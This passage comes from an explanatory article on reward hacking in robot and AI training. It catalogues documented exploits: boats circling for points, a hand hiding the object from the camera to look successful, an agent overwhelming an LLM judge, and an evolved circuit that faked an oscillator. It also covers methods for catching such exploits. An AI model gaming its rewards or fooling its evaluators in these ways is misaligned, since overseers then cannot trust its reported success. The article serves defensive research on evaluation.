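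Their analysis also predicts that, among outcomes with equal rewards, the one that is most common at the start eventually displaces the others. If robots learn in the same way, a trick could take over even when real successes are more common overall. For example, five different grasps might each succeed in 2% of early attempts, for 10% in total, while a single trick accounts for 5%. The trick would then be the most common way to earn the reward.

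### Random errors and errors that a policy can repeat

QT-Opt learned to grasp well even though some of its labels were wrong. In the example above, however, the share of false successes grew from 5% to 88%. The results differ because some errors occur at random, while others result from actions the policy can repeat.

Suppose errors are random, so that every failure has the same chance of passing and every success the same chance of being missed. Let the false-positive rate be f₊ and the false-negative rate f₋. A failure then earns f₊ on average, a success earns 1 − f₋, and the difference between them is

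J = 1 − f₊ − f₋

Random errors in a success criterion shrink the difference in average reward between success and failure without favouring any particular kind of failure. Rad and colleagues measure this difference with J, the rate at which the criterion accepts successes minus the rate at which it accepts failures. They predict that a policy improves if J is above zero, drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. They found the same boundary at zero when they trained a language model to write Python programs and corrupted its rewards at random.

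This changes how to interpret the earlier example, in which a 3% false-positive rate made about half of the labeled successes false. J is 0.97 in that example, so if the errors are random, a real grasp earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0.03 on average. If the false positives all come from knocking the block upwards, that behaviour earns a reward of 1 every time.

QT-Opt's known errors were false negatives. The policy would have had difficulty learning to produce false positives, because it had already ended the episode when the robot took its two photographs. A policy that could still move the arm between the photographs might have learned to cause them by disturbing the bin.

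When training includes a penalty for leaving the starting policy, random errors limit how much it can raise the success rate, because J multiplies the reward in the exponent. If 10% of attempts succeed at first and β is 0.5, training with correct labels raises the success rate to 45%. With random false-positive and false-negative rates of 25% each, J is 0.5 and the success rate reaches only 23%, however long training continues.

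Checking at every step also makes random errors more harmful. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) trained a simulated arm to reach a point in space and flipped some of its rewards at random. The arm still learned when a very large share of its successes went unrewarded, but its performance fell sharply as the share of failures that were rewarded increased.

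Besides rewarding the wrong places, the false positives probably made the scores too noisy to learn from. If 10% of failed steps earn a reward, an arm collects about five false rewards in a 50-step episode, give or take two. An arm that is starting to learn and touches the target for two steps per episode earns only about two more rewards than one that never touches it, a difference that is hard to distinguish from random variation. QT-Opt labeled each episode only once, so an episode could earn at most one false reward.

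The best controlled evidence on repeatable errors comes from language models, not robots. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in the programs and models that score language models during training. They conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Much of their evidence on repeatable errors comes from arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, who chose the checker's mistakes and could compare every reward with the right answer.

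With a correct checker, one model reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When the word was "Certainly", it levelled off at 64.3%. Random errors by the checker mostly just delayed learning.

The two words had different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. A model rewarded for "python" began writing code and inventing its output, which replaced the arithmetic. A robot could make both kinds of error. If pausing in front of the camera triggers a false pass, the robot can pause and still grasp the block, but if knocking the block into the air triggers it, the robot cannot also grasp the block.

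Whether a policy learns to exploit an error also depends on how reliably the error produces reward. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy did not exploit a false positive that occurred only half the time. This fits the rule about competing outcomes, since a trick rewarded half the time has to yield more reward overall than whatever else the policy can do.

In another experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, much like a robot's success threshold. By about the fiftieth training step, nearly every wrong answer the model gave was close enough to pass. Almost every attempt then earned the same reward, and learning stalled below the level reached with a correct checker. The researchers next accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. This halved the range of accepted errors, so the checker made fewer mistakes at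 the start, but the final results were worse, so comparing the two checkers' error rates before training would have favoured the one that taught the model less well.

Some errors follow a regular pattern, but the policy cannot make them more frequent. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which faulty tests accepted wrong programs for certain programming tasks. The errors raised the training reward by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems, and they did not become more common over 800 training steps. Similarly, glare through a window at sunset might spoil a robot's labels for half an hour. The robot cannot control when the glare occurs, so it has little to learn from these errors.

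These experiments show how repeatable errors can affect training, but their numbers do not apply to robots. A language model already writes "python" in some of its answers, so training has something to reinforce from the start. A robot has to discover a trick through physical attempts, each of which takes seconds. Even when the errors are random, results vary widely between models. Gupta and Joshi report that one model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 76% after training with correct rewards, while another model collapsed with 30% flipped.

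The same initial error rate can lead to very different results. Suppose a finger-gap test wrongly passes 1% of early attempts. If sensor noise causes these errors, the robot can't make them more frequent, but if they happen because the fingers sometimes close on the rim of the bin, the robot can grip the rim every time. With 10% real successes at the start and β at 0.2, the formula predicts that gripping the rim will grow from 1% of attempts to about 9%.

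## Unintended behaviours and the faults that produce them

Gripping the rim of a bin is a hypothetical exploit, but researchers have recorded many real ones. The behaviour alone does not identify the fault, so it helps to sort the cases by what was wrong with the reward.

### The wrong reference point

Popov and colleagues gave a simulated arm a reward of 0.25 for lifting a brick 3 cm. They measured the brick's height from the wrong point, so the arm could earn the reward by flipping the brick instead.

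The error from measuring height at the wrong point depends on the object's shape. A brick 6 cm long, 3 cm wide and 2 cm high reaches 2 cm above the table when it lies flat. When it stands on end, its centre is at 3 cm and its upper end at 6 cm, so code that measures height near that end gives the full reward even though the brick never left the table. A fixed point on the underside can cause the same error, because the underside turns with the brick. The code has to find the lowest point at every step, as Riedmiller and colleagues' lifting reward did.

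*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that Peter Krcah ran into this fault twice. He wanted simulated creatures made of blocks to jump, and he used evolutionary search, in which a program scores many candidates, keeps the best, makes altered copies of them and repeats. His first rule scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced a tall tower that scored well without moving.

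Krcah then scored the height of whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times better, again without jumping. They had grown into a long pole with a heavy head, and they kicked off and toppled head first, swinging the foot of the pole high into the air. The second rule had removed the reward for standing tall, but it still measured the height of one fixed block rather than whether the whole creature had left the ground.

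### A partial reward worth keeping

For the full stacking task, Popov and colleagues built their reward out of stages.

| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fingers close to the brick | 0.125, or rising smoothly from 0 to 0.125 |
| Brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Held brick approaching the stacking site | rising smoothly from 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

In one reported failure, a robot arm picked up a brick but did not stack it, because letting go ended the reward for grasping before the reward for stacking began.

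A simplified version shows how strong this pull can be. Suppose the arm earns 0.25 per step for holding the brick and 1 per step once the bricks are stacked, with 10 unpaid steps in between and a discount factor of 0.95. Holding on indefinitely is worth

0.25 / (1 − 0.95) = 5

If an attempt to stack succeeds with probability p, and a failed attempt earns nothing afterwards, letting go is worth

p × 0.95¹⁰ / (1 − 0.95) ≈ 12p

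Trying to stack increases the expected reward only if it succeeds more than about 42% of the time. An arm that has never stacked anything succeeds far less often, and training will teach it to hold on tighter before it has had enough practice at stacking to improve.

The 42% figure falls to 36% if the arm can recover from a failed attempt and is holding the brick again 30 steps after letting go. It falls to 17% if the designer cuts the holding reward to 0.1. A time limit has the opposite effect. Without discounting, an arm with 13 steps left earns 3.25 by holding on and 3 by stacking, even if the stack is certain to succeed.

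When episodes began with both bricks on the table, the arm learned the whole task only with the smoothly rising reward. With fixed rewards for reaching, grasping and stacking, it learned to grasp and went no further. By the arithmetic above, the rising reward should have made matters worse, because it gives up to 0.5 for a brick held near the stacking site. With the same 10-step gap, stacking would have to work 84% of the time. The rising reward probably succeeded because it led the arm to a place where letting go often worked and where the gap without reward was short.

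In another of Popov and colleagues' failures, the rewards for the same stages, reaching and grasping, taught the arm a grip that was unsuitable for stacking. The arm gets the same reward for holding a brick with a finger underneath it as for holding it by its sides, but the finger is in the way when the arm tries to press the brick down onto another. The reward for completing a stage did not depend on whether the arm and brick were well positioned for the next one.

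### Motion without progress

In 2004 Peter Vamplew trained a robot built from Lego Mindstorms to follow a path. He rewarded it for staying on the path, and it learned to go back and forth along a straight stretch. The reward didn't depend on progress along the path, and the robot could only lose the path at a bend, so it could keep earning the reward by staying on the straight stretch.

Rewarding speed does not necessarily solve this. *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) trained a physical four-legged robot with a reward of up to 14 per step. Four posture terms were worth up to 1 each. The speed term was worth 5 if the robot stood still or moved backwards, and rose to 10 if it moved straight ahead at 0.3 metres per second or faster. With perfect posture, the robot would therefore earn 9 per step for standing and 14 for walking at that speed. If it rocked forwards and backwards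 at the same speed, spending half its time on each, it would average 11.5 without going anywhere.

Wu and colleagues report no rocking back and forth. Their robot learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour, and walking earned the most reward. However, a robot that had learned to rock but not yet to walk would have risked losing reward by trying other movements. If the reward subtracted as much for backward motion as it added for forward motion, rocking would earn no more than standing still.

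A criterion based on speed can also reward falling. In 1994 Karl Sims used evolutionary search to breed simulated creatures that moved across the ground, and scored them on their average speed over ten seconds. Instead of limbs, the creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over. Some added a somersault to travel further. Lehman and colleagues explain that this was fixed by letting each creature topple and settle before the program began measuring.

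### Rewards that a robot can collect again

Video games provide clear examples of repeatable rewards. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the case of *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that also gives points for hitting targets along the course. The learning program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, while its boat caught fire and collided with others. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

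A combat benchmark based on *StarCraft II* rewarded damage to an enemy's health or shields. Some enemies' shields grow back, and the reward function subtracted nothing when they did, so the trained teams let the shields recover and then damaged them again for more reward.

Wu and colleagues trained a physical arm to move balls from one bin to another. The arm earned 1 for grasping a ball, which the code detected when the gripper closed only partway. It lost 1 for releasing the ball over the same bin and earned 10 for placing it in the other bin. With two of the learning algorithms they tried, Rainbow and PPO, the arm learned only to grasp balls and immediately drop them where they came from.

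This looks like a robot collecting the grasping reward over and over, but the penalty makes that a poor living. Suppose the discount factor is 0.95, and the arm drops each ball one step after grasping it and grasps another nine steps later. Counting from a grasp:

| Behaviour | Value without the penalty | Value with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp and drop forever | 2.5 | 0.12 |
| Grasp once and hold on | 1 | 1 |
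| Move one ball in 20 steps, then stop | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Whatever its purpose, the penalty cancelled nearly all the reward from the cycle of grasping and dropping. An arm that repeated the cycle would have received more reward by doing nothing after its first grasp. Only a learner that ignored everything beyond the present step would value the two options equally, which fits Wu and colleagues' description of the behaviour as short-sighted.

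This case is a failure to learn, because the robot earned little reward and did not do the task. The same reward function was good enough for Dreamer, the algorithm the paper was testing, which learns to predict the results of its actions and practises on those predictions. After eight hours, Dreamer was moving about 2.5 balls a minute. A designer who diagnosed reward hacking from a video of the other two algorithms might have spent days rewriting a reward function that worked.

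### Appearance in place of the outcome

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects without writing a success criterion. As Dharna and colleagues describe it, a person watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal, and the software derived a reward from those choices. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which made it appear to be holding the object from that one viewpoint.

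The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. The person was right to check whether the hand held the object, but the image did not show enough to tell. A fixed rule that reads a single camera image would have the same weakness and would make the same mistake every time. Images can also mislead in other ways, for instance when a robot performs the right action on the wrong object.

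The same fault has appeared in hardware, though in a circuit rather than a robot. In a 2002 experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, Bird and Layzell used evolutionary search to configure a real circuit board. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, but left out the capacitors that normally set its rhythm. They scored circuits for producing any output signal, for a frequency near 25,000 cycles per second, and for steadiness.

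One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency was unstable. It had become a radio receiver, using the tracks on the board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers. The program sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, or about 50 cycles at the target frequency, which was short enough for the received signal to look steady. It scored only the output wave and didn't test whether the circuit had generated it.

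### Constraints that nobody wrote down

Sometimes the criterion measures the right outcome, but the robot achieves it in a way the designer had thought impossible. Iqbal, Tremblay and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Sim-to-Real Directional Semantic Grasping*, trained a simulated gripper to pick up household objects. Their success criterion was stricter than many, because the gripper had to lift the object and still be holding it afterwards, with the simulator calculating the forces between the fingers and the object. They also subtracted reward if the gripper moved the object before trying to grasp it.

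The policy learned to press the gripper down on top of the object. The objects were rigid, so a real gripper would have stopped there. In the simulator, a flaw in the physics eventually let the fingers snap into place around the object, and the lift succeeded. The success label was correct within the simulation, because the gripper was holding the object, but it was a false positive as a prediction of what a real robot could do.

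Iqbal and colleagues trained on attempts they had recorded beforehand with a partly random policy that tended to move towards the object. Some of those attempts had presumably ended in a snap by accident, which would have been enough for training to reinforce it. The researchers added a penalty for force on the fingertips before the grasp. Policies trained in the simulator then had mixed results on a physical robot. In grasps from above, the robot picked up a mustard bottle every time but a soup can only a third of the time.

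A robot can also use contact with an object to get round a deliberate restriction. Ecarlat and colleagues, whose work appears in Lehman and colleagues' collection, used an evolutionary method called MAP-Elites to find ways for an arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. MAP-Elites keeps the best example it finds of each kind of behaviour, instead of a single winner. In one experiment, the researchers disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. The search found a fast sweep across the table that struck the box at the right angle to force the fingers open and wedge it between them.

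Lehman and colleagues do not specify whether this arm was physical or simulated, and they report no repair. The sweep is a curiosity in a simulator, but on a real arm it could be a useful recovery from a broken motor or could permanently break the gripper. A score based on where the box ends up cannot distinguish these two outcomes.

In a related case from the same collection, this time in simulation, Moriarty and Miikkulainen were training a robot arm to reach a point in the air when it suddenly began taking five times as long to learn. A change to the simulator had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor. The arm had learned to swing its elbow slowly away from the target and whip it back, so that its momentum turned the whole robot. The slow learning revealed the fault, which the success rate alone might never have done because the arm was still completing the task.

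Code that seems to have another purpose can also constrain a robot's behaviour. Simulations of a walking humanoid usually end the episode when the torso drops below a certain height, because simulating a fallen robot wastes computing time. Batra and colleagues told Dharna and colleagues that they removed this cutoff in 2024 to see what would happen. They were searching for as many different gaits as possible, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and had assumed that a gait with both feet in the air was impossible. The humanoid fell over at once and slid along on its hips, holding its torso and hands up, with its feet hardly touching the ground.

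Cully and colleagues had made the same assumption about a simulated six-legged robot, and it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Both searches were designed to find unusual gaits, so neither robot was cheating. But the humanoid shows that a programmer who wanted it to walk upright, and deleted the height cutoff to simplify the code, would have deleted part of the specification. Wu and colleagues wrote the equivalent constraint into the reward for their four-legged robot, which received the speed term only while it was sufficiently upright and its legs were close to a standing pose.

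### Harm that the check does not measure

A robot can also meet the success criterion but cause damage on the way. In *SafeManip*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) looked for this in simulated kitchen and tabletop tasks. They ran seven trained policies, all released by other developers, 50 times each on every task the policy was tested on. The simulator's own check determined whether the robot had succeeded, while a second program checked the whole rollout against rules about the order of events. For example, the robot must keep a stable grip on an object until it releases it, and the released object must come to rest. After touching raw food, the robot must be sanitised before it touches anything clean.

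On RoboCasa365, a set of 50 kitchen tasks, between 29% and 42% of each policy's rollouts broke at least one rule. On LIBERO, a set of 40 simpler tasks, the range was 3% to 27%. Some of the rollouts that broke a rule still counted as successes. For example, a robot might knock over one object while putting another in the right place, and the rollout would pass a check of the second object's final position.

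These percentages can mislead because a policy that barely moves has few chances to break a rule, so *SafeManip* also counts violations per opportunity, such as the share of releases that were unstable. Failed rollouts broke rules 1.7 to 7 times as often per opportunity as successful ones. Successful rollouts still broke a rule between about once in 140 and once in 24 opportunities, depending on the policy and the set of tasks. Some violations result more from the tasks than from the robots, because contamination is part of certain tasks.

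Tasks that involved plating and serving food were an exception to the general pattern. Across the policies, successful rollouts had about 10 violations per 100 opportunities, compared with about 6 for all rollouts. The paper interprets this as robots reaching the goal through unsafe contact. That is plausible, because pushing other things aside is often the quickest way to put a plate down, but the averages do not show that the contact helped.

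Policies that succeeded more often were not reliably safer. On LIBERO, they broke fewer rules per opportunity. On RoboCasa365, there was no clear relationship between success and rule-breaking, but with only five policies, one would have been hard to detect.

In a separate test in unfamiliar kitchens, telling one policy to act safely reduced its success rate much more than its rule violations. Without a safety instruction, the policy succeeded in 43.9% of its rollouts and broke a rule in 71.8%. When the researchers added a short instruction to put safety first, success fell to 26.4% and violations to 69.4%. With a longer instruction that listed the hazards, success fell to 6.9%, and 65.1% of rollouts still broke a rule.

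None of these violations is reward hacking, because Huang, Huynh and colleagues trained no policies, and the ones they tested had learned mainly from demonstrations and not from the success check. The violations show what such a check would overlook if someone trained a policy on it. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, describe systems in which the simulator's success check is the only reward. Training of that kind does not discourage a harmful habit that leaves the reward unchanged, and it tends to reinforce the habit if the harmful route is faster or more reliable.

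### How far the record can be trusted

Most of these cases come from people who noticed something odd and wrote it down. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on research mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues chose 26 for theirs. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both collections, and both teams looked for surprises. A robot that learns to lift a block 3.1 cm when the job needed 6 cm is unlikely to be included, though faults like that may well be more common than surprising ones such as radio receivers.

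There is also a bias towards under-reporting. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually treat such behaviour as a nuisance, fix the bug and leave it out of the paper. The published cases could therefore be rare failures in a field where criteria mostly work, or a few reported examples of a routine problem. Ten reported exploits would mean a rate of 10% if they came from 100 training runs and 0.1% if they came from 10,000, and nobody has counted the runs.

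A good anecdote can establish that a particular fault is able to produce a particular behaviour. The evidence is strongest when the researchers changed one thing and the behaviour stopped, as with the depth cues for the robot hand. Without such a fix, the explanation is usually the researchers' own interpretation of what they saw. It may be right, but a plausible interpretation can easily fail a check of the arithmetic, as it did for the grasp-and-drop arm.

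Documented cases are especially rare for physical robots. Only the path-following robot and the radio circuit definitely exploited their scores on hardware. This may be partly because real robots cannot exploit bugs in simulated physics. They also make far fewer attempts than simulated robots, so they have less chance of finding a trick by accident. However, their sensors create opportunities for exploitation that a simulator with perfect information does not. The shortage of cases is therefore weak evidence that hardware is safe from such exploits.

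Wan and colleagues find the same gap in the wider literature. Researchers have measured how far training can raise a language model's score before its real performance starts to fall, but robotics has no comparable measurement for trained success detectors and reward models. For hand-written checks of a robot's final state, the survey cites work on language models to show that training can find attempts that pass without doing the task. *SafeManip* counted every rollout but involved no training. The anecdotes do come from training, but they don't include a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. Estimating how often robots exploit their criteria would require counting every run during training and checking the apparent successes as carefully as the failures.

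## Checking a criterion before and during training

A designer can find many faults in a success criterion before training by running its code on attempts whose true outcomes a person already knows. For a rule that rewards lifting a block, a day's work might produce 30 real lifts, 100 ordinary failures and a few dozen failures that look like successes. Training changes which attempts the robot makes, so the designer has to keep checking the criterion throughout training.

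### Collecting and labeling the test attempts

A robot that cannot yet do the task will not produce real successes, so a person has to create them by steering the arm by remote control or putting the block in its gripper. Ordinary failures are easy to collect because an untrained policy produces them constantly. Near-misses take more thought, and for the lifting rule they might include a block tipped onto one corner, a block knocked upwards, a block that rises and slips, the wrong block held firmly, and an empty gripper at lifting height.

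The test should also include an episode in which the robot does nothing, since a criterion that passes at the start rewards the robot for staying idle. In *RoMA*, Hu, Diao and colleagues (2026) required this of 5,000 simulated tasks that a software agent wrote for training a robot policy. Each success check had to fail on the starting scene, pass on a finished one and fail on every near-miss supplied with the task, such as a swap in which only one of two objects had moved. The agent could test a draft any number of times, and 12.9% of the test reports flagged a faulty check. It revised 20.1% of the tasks after such a report. These checks could read every object's exact position, whereas a rule that depends on real sensors can go wrong in more ways. About 14% of the accepted tasks had no near-miss, so the test was weaker for them.

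Whether each attempt succeeded has to be judged from something other than the sensor that the criterion reads. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) simulated a two-armed robot that transferred a cube or inserted a peg, and varied the objects' positions and friction so that some attempts failed. A simple check of the robot's joint readings decided whether to report success, and the simulator's record of the objects showed whether the attempt had succeeded. Among 500 reported successes on each task, 47.6% of the cube transfers and 31.8% of the insertions had actually failed. Bedi deliberately caused these failures, so the percentages do not estimate how often an ordinary check is wrong.

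Bedi then trained classifiers to find the false successes. One that used joint motion caught 65% of the failed insertions, and one that used a camera image of the final scene caught 94%. The 65% would probably be lower on a real robot, because that classifier relied on differences in joint speed too small for real sensors to detect.

On a physical robot, the independent label usually comes from a person watching video. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) describes a plan for this but has no results yet. The researchers will define success before collecting any data. For a pick-and-place task, the correct object must rest in the intended container for a set time after release, within a deadline and with no disqualifying event. People will then label the videos without knowing the robot's reward or training method. Having two people label the same clips also helps, because if they disagree on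 5% of them, a measured false-positive rate of 2% means little.

Missed successes and false positives need separate figures. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports a success detector that judged 468 of 500 simulated attempts correctly, or 93.6%. The published counts imply that it missed 8 of 276 successes but passed 24 of 224 failures, a false-positive rate of 10.7%.

The researchers set the detector's threshold on one group of 500 attempts and tested it on another. If a designer instead tries twenty thresholds on one group and reports the best result from that same group, the result is partly due to luck.

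### Trying to cheat the criterion

Once the criterion has passed the recorded test, someone should try to earn the reward without doing the task, either by remote control or with a short script. The designer should record how often each working trick passes and how many steps it takes, because the robot is more likely to learn a trick instead of the intended behaviour if the trick is more reliable or faster. A trick that passes 70% of the time in 20 steps is reason to repair the criterion before training starts, while one that passes 5% of the time in 60 steps is a smaller worry, at least until the robot gets better at it.

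Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, checked a reward before training a simulated cleaning robot on it. The robot moved around a board of 25 squares, four of them dirty. It could carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and its reward counted the squares that did not look dirty. Osei scripted one policy that always covered the dirt and another that always delivered it to the bin, and ran both on 20 random layouts. The covering policy ended with an average reward of 24.0 and no deliveries, while the delivery policy ended with 23.9 and 3.6 deliveries.

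A neural network trained on this reward then learned to cover dirt and delivered none. The two short scripts had exposed the problem before training. But Osei built the flaw in on purpose, so the example is weak evidence of how often such scripts would find an unknown fault.

People can only script the tricks they think of. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, describes how researchers tested its scoring program by altering correct sequences of actions in ways that should either preserve or spoil the result, then checking that the program scored them correctly. But an agent trained against the first version of that program learned to write increasingly complex code into its answers. The code overwhelmed the language model that judged part of each answer, and the model passed wrong answers. Making random changes to the scripts, running thousands of them in a simulator and watching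 every run that passes would cover more tricks, but still not everything a policy might try.

### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose the criterion correctly rejects all 100 failures in a test. If its true false-positive rate is f₊, the chance of that result is

(1 − f₊)¹⁰⁰

which equals 5% when f₊ is about 3%. The clean test therefore rules out rates above 3% with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out a rate of 2%. For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of failures gives roughly the highest rate that a clean test still allows.

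How much damage a 3% rate does depends on how often the robot succeeds. If p is the share of attempts that really succeed and f₋ is the false-negative rate, the share of labeled successes that are real is

p(1 − f₋) / [p(1 − f₋) + (1 − p)f₊]

Suppose the criterion detects 95% of real successes and mislabels 3% of failures as successes. If the robot succeeds in 5% of 10,000 attempts, the criterion labels 475 real successes and 285 failures as successes, so about 62% of the labeled successes are real. If the robot succeeds in only 1% of attempts, those counts become 95 and 297, and about 24% of the labeled successes are real.

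| Failures tested, with none accepted | False-positive rate still possible | Real share of labeled successes, robot succeeds 5% of the time | Real share, robot succeeds 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 22% | 5% |
| 100 | 3% | 62% | 24% |
| 300 | 1% | 83% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 94% | 76% |

These are upper limits for a test with no errors, and the true rate may be much lower. But published tests are often small. The success-detection test in *TOPReward* (2026) contains 129 failed attempts, and *GroundedDream* tested its detector on 15 attempts for each physical task, including both successes and failures. The plan in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* sets a target false-positive rate of at most 2%. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence takes at least 149 failed attempts, with none misjudged as a success. That is more than the plan's minimum of 100 baseline trials, but the plan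 doesn't specify the size of the final test. At 30 seconds per attempt, a robot can produce 300 failed attempts in two and a half hours.

The same formula supports using a strict threshold while successes are rare, as *OS-Themis* (2026) argues for agents that operate computer interfaces. If a higher threshold lowered the detection rate from 95% to 80% but also lowered the false positive rate from 3% to 0.5%, the share of reported successes that are real would rise from 24% to 62% at a 1% success rate.

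All these figures assume that the robot will keep failing in the same ways as in the test. Suppose a criterion rejects every ordinary failure but accepts 40% of the attempts in which the arm knocks the block upwards, and these attempts make up 2% of early failures. The overall false-positive rate is 0.8%, and a random sample of 100 early failures would contain no false positives 45% of the time. If these attempts grow to half of all failures during training, the overall rate rises to 20%. A separate test of ten such attempts would almost certainly have revealed the fault, so each kind of near-miss needs its own test group and error rate.

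### Keeping one measure out of the reward

Once training begins, the designer needs a measure of the task that never affects the reward, such as a scale under the destination box or a person's judgment of video recordings. *SOLE-R1* (2026) describes robots that learned from a video model's scores. The researchers periodically measured the robots' success with criteria hidden from both the policy and the model, typically running 20 episodes per evaluation in simulation and 10 on a physical robot.

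Ten episodes give only a rough estimate, since seven successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. The criteria in *SOLE-R1* also counted an episode as a success if the condition held at any step, so an episode could pass even if the robot lifted the object and then dropped it. A separate measure of success is only useful if it is unlikely to make the same mistake as the reward.

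*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) tracked both measures through a long simulated run. A trained model's judgment of each attempt was the only reward, while the simulator recorded whether the robot had succeeded. Over the first 300 or so policy updates, true success rose from about 55% to 70%. The model's false-positive rate also rose, from about 8% to 30%, but because there were fewer failures to misjudge, false successes grew only from about 4% to 9% of all attempts. After that, true success stalled and then fell, while the model still passed a large share of the attempts. Someone tracking only the reward would have seen the policy improve and then level off.

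In a second run, which the researchers stopped after 200 updates, true success was still rising even though the false-positive rate had reached about 35%. So a rising false-positive rate alone is not a reason to stop training. A fall in the separate measure is a much better reason, and if an earlier copy of the policy was saved, the designer can go back to it.

A third run shows that being strict doesn't always work. Its reward model accepted only 10% to 20% of failures but missed 20% to 30% of real successes, and the policy didn't improve in 200 updates. J, the model's acceptance rate for successes minus its acceptance rate for failures, was about 0.6, so if its errors had been random, the policy should still have learned, but slowly. The model may have been missing a particular kind of success, or the run may have been too short. It is hard to know with only one run per setting.

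Besides logging a separate measure, someone should regularly watch a random sample of the labeled successes. If one in ten is false, a sample of 30 clips has a 96% chance of including at least one false success. Watching 30 ten-second clips takes five minutes. Choosing the fastest episodes, or those closest to the threshold, may uncover a fault sooner, but it will exaggerate how common the fault is. The reviewer should check both what the robot did and which object it handled. *Robometer* (2026) reports that RoboReward, a competing reward model, frequently gave its top score when the robot was moving the wrong object. Watching a few clips of labeled failures can also catch false negatives.

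### Warning signs and their innocent causes

If a lifting rule has a 3 cm threshold and most passes have begun to fall between 3.0 and 3.3 cm, the robot may be tilting the block or relying on sensor noise to pass. It may also have learned to lift accurately and stop as soon as it earns the reward. Finger-gap readings can cluster simply because all the objects in the bin are the same width. Measuring the same attempts with another sensor shows whether the lifts are real, but whether 3.1 cm is high enough depends on what the task requires.

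A sudden fall in the time to success can mean that the policy has found a shortcut. Some speedup is normal because discounting rewards faster success, and a better grasp can cause a sudden, real improvement. Times can also fall because someone has started placing objects closer to the arm or has lowered the control rate, so that each step covers more movement. Calculating the fewest steps in which the robot could do the task helps identify false successes. If the arm needs at least 15 steps to reach the block, a success at step 8 is false.

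*Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) used timing to look for bad labels on a physical robot. Every episode began with the target out of view, so the paper treated a high reward in the first 30% of an episode as a sign of mislabeling. This rule flagged 2.7% of the episodes in one dataset and 68.8% in another, though it could wrongly flag an episode in which the robot happened to find the target quickly. The paper also concluded that cleaner rewards went with better performance, but the evidence is mixed. Robots trained on the cleaner dataset found the target more often, 92% of the time against 81%, yet both groups completed the task 44.4% of the time.

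The most direct sign of reward hacking is a reward that keeps rising while the separate measure stays flat, but this pattern can have other causes. A ten-episode evaluation can easily miss a real improvement, and a shaped reward may rise long before the robot first completes the task. The separate measure may have its own false negatives, or the evaluation may start from harder positions than training does. Running more evaluation episodes and watching the episodes labeled as successes will usually show whether the robot is exploiting the reward.

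Software can detect some of these patterns. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built detectors for 15 simulated environments, including video games and walking robots. Some compared the reward with a separately defined true objective, and others looked for odd sequences of actions or implausibly high scores. On 2,156 episodes that experts had labeled, 78.4% of the alerts were correct, and the detectors caught 81.7% of the reward hacking.

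Results on a new robot would probably be worse, because Shihab and colleagues tuned the alarm thresholds on those same labeled episodes, although they used cross-validation to limit the bias. The alarms that compare the reward with the true objective need a measurement of that objective, so the designer still has to find a way to measure it.

### Judges that the policy never trained against

In *No Free Checker*, Wan and colleagues compare the availability and credibility of methods for judging robots. *Availability* covers how many resources a verdict takes, how early in an attempt it arrives and how often the robot can get one. *Credibility* is how much a person can learn about the task from a high score. They group the methods by whether the verdict comes from people, written rules, trained models or signals that the robot's own models already compute, such as a policy's uncertainty about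 its next action. Broadly, the fewer resources a verdict takes, the less a person can learn from a high score. For example, using a policy's confidence takes no extra resources, but the robot can fail even when that confidence is high.

The survey bases this generalization on how the methods work and does not measure credibility on a common scale. Exceptions include the person who judged a simulated hand from a single camera view and was easier to fool than a good touch sensor would have been.

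How accurate a judge must be depends on how its score is used. Wan and colleagues describe four uses: choosing which recorded attempts to train on, ranking policies or candidate actions, supplying the reward, and deciding during operation whether the robot may carry out an action. When the score only selects recordings or ranks candidates, no policy has learned to exploit its errors, so the average error rate is a reasonable guide. When the score supplies the reward or approves actions, the average error rate is not enough, because the policy can learn to repeat a rare error. Testing a criterion on recorded attempts therefore overestimates how reliable it will be as a reward.

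To find out how much of an improvement is real, they propose a panel of judges that the policy never trained against. At each saved stage of training, the panel would re-score the attempts that the training judge had passed, and the researchers would report the share it rejected. They also propose comparing the two judges' gains between the first and last saved policies:

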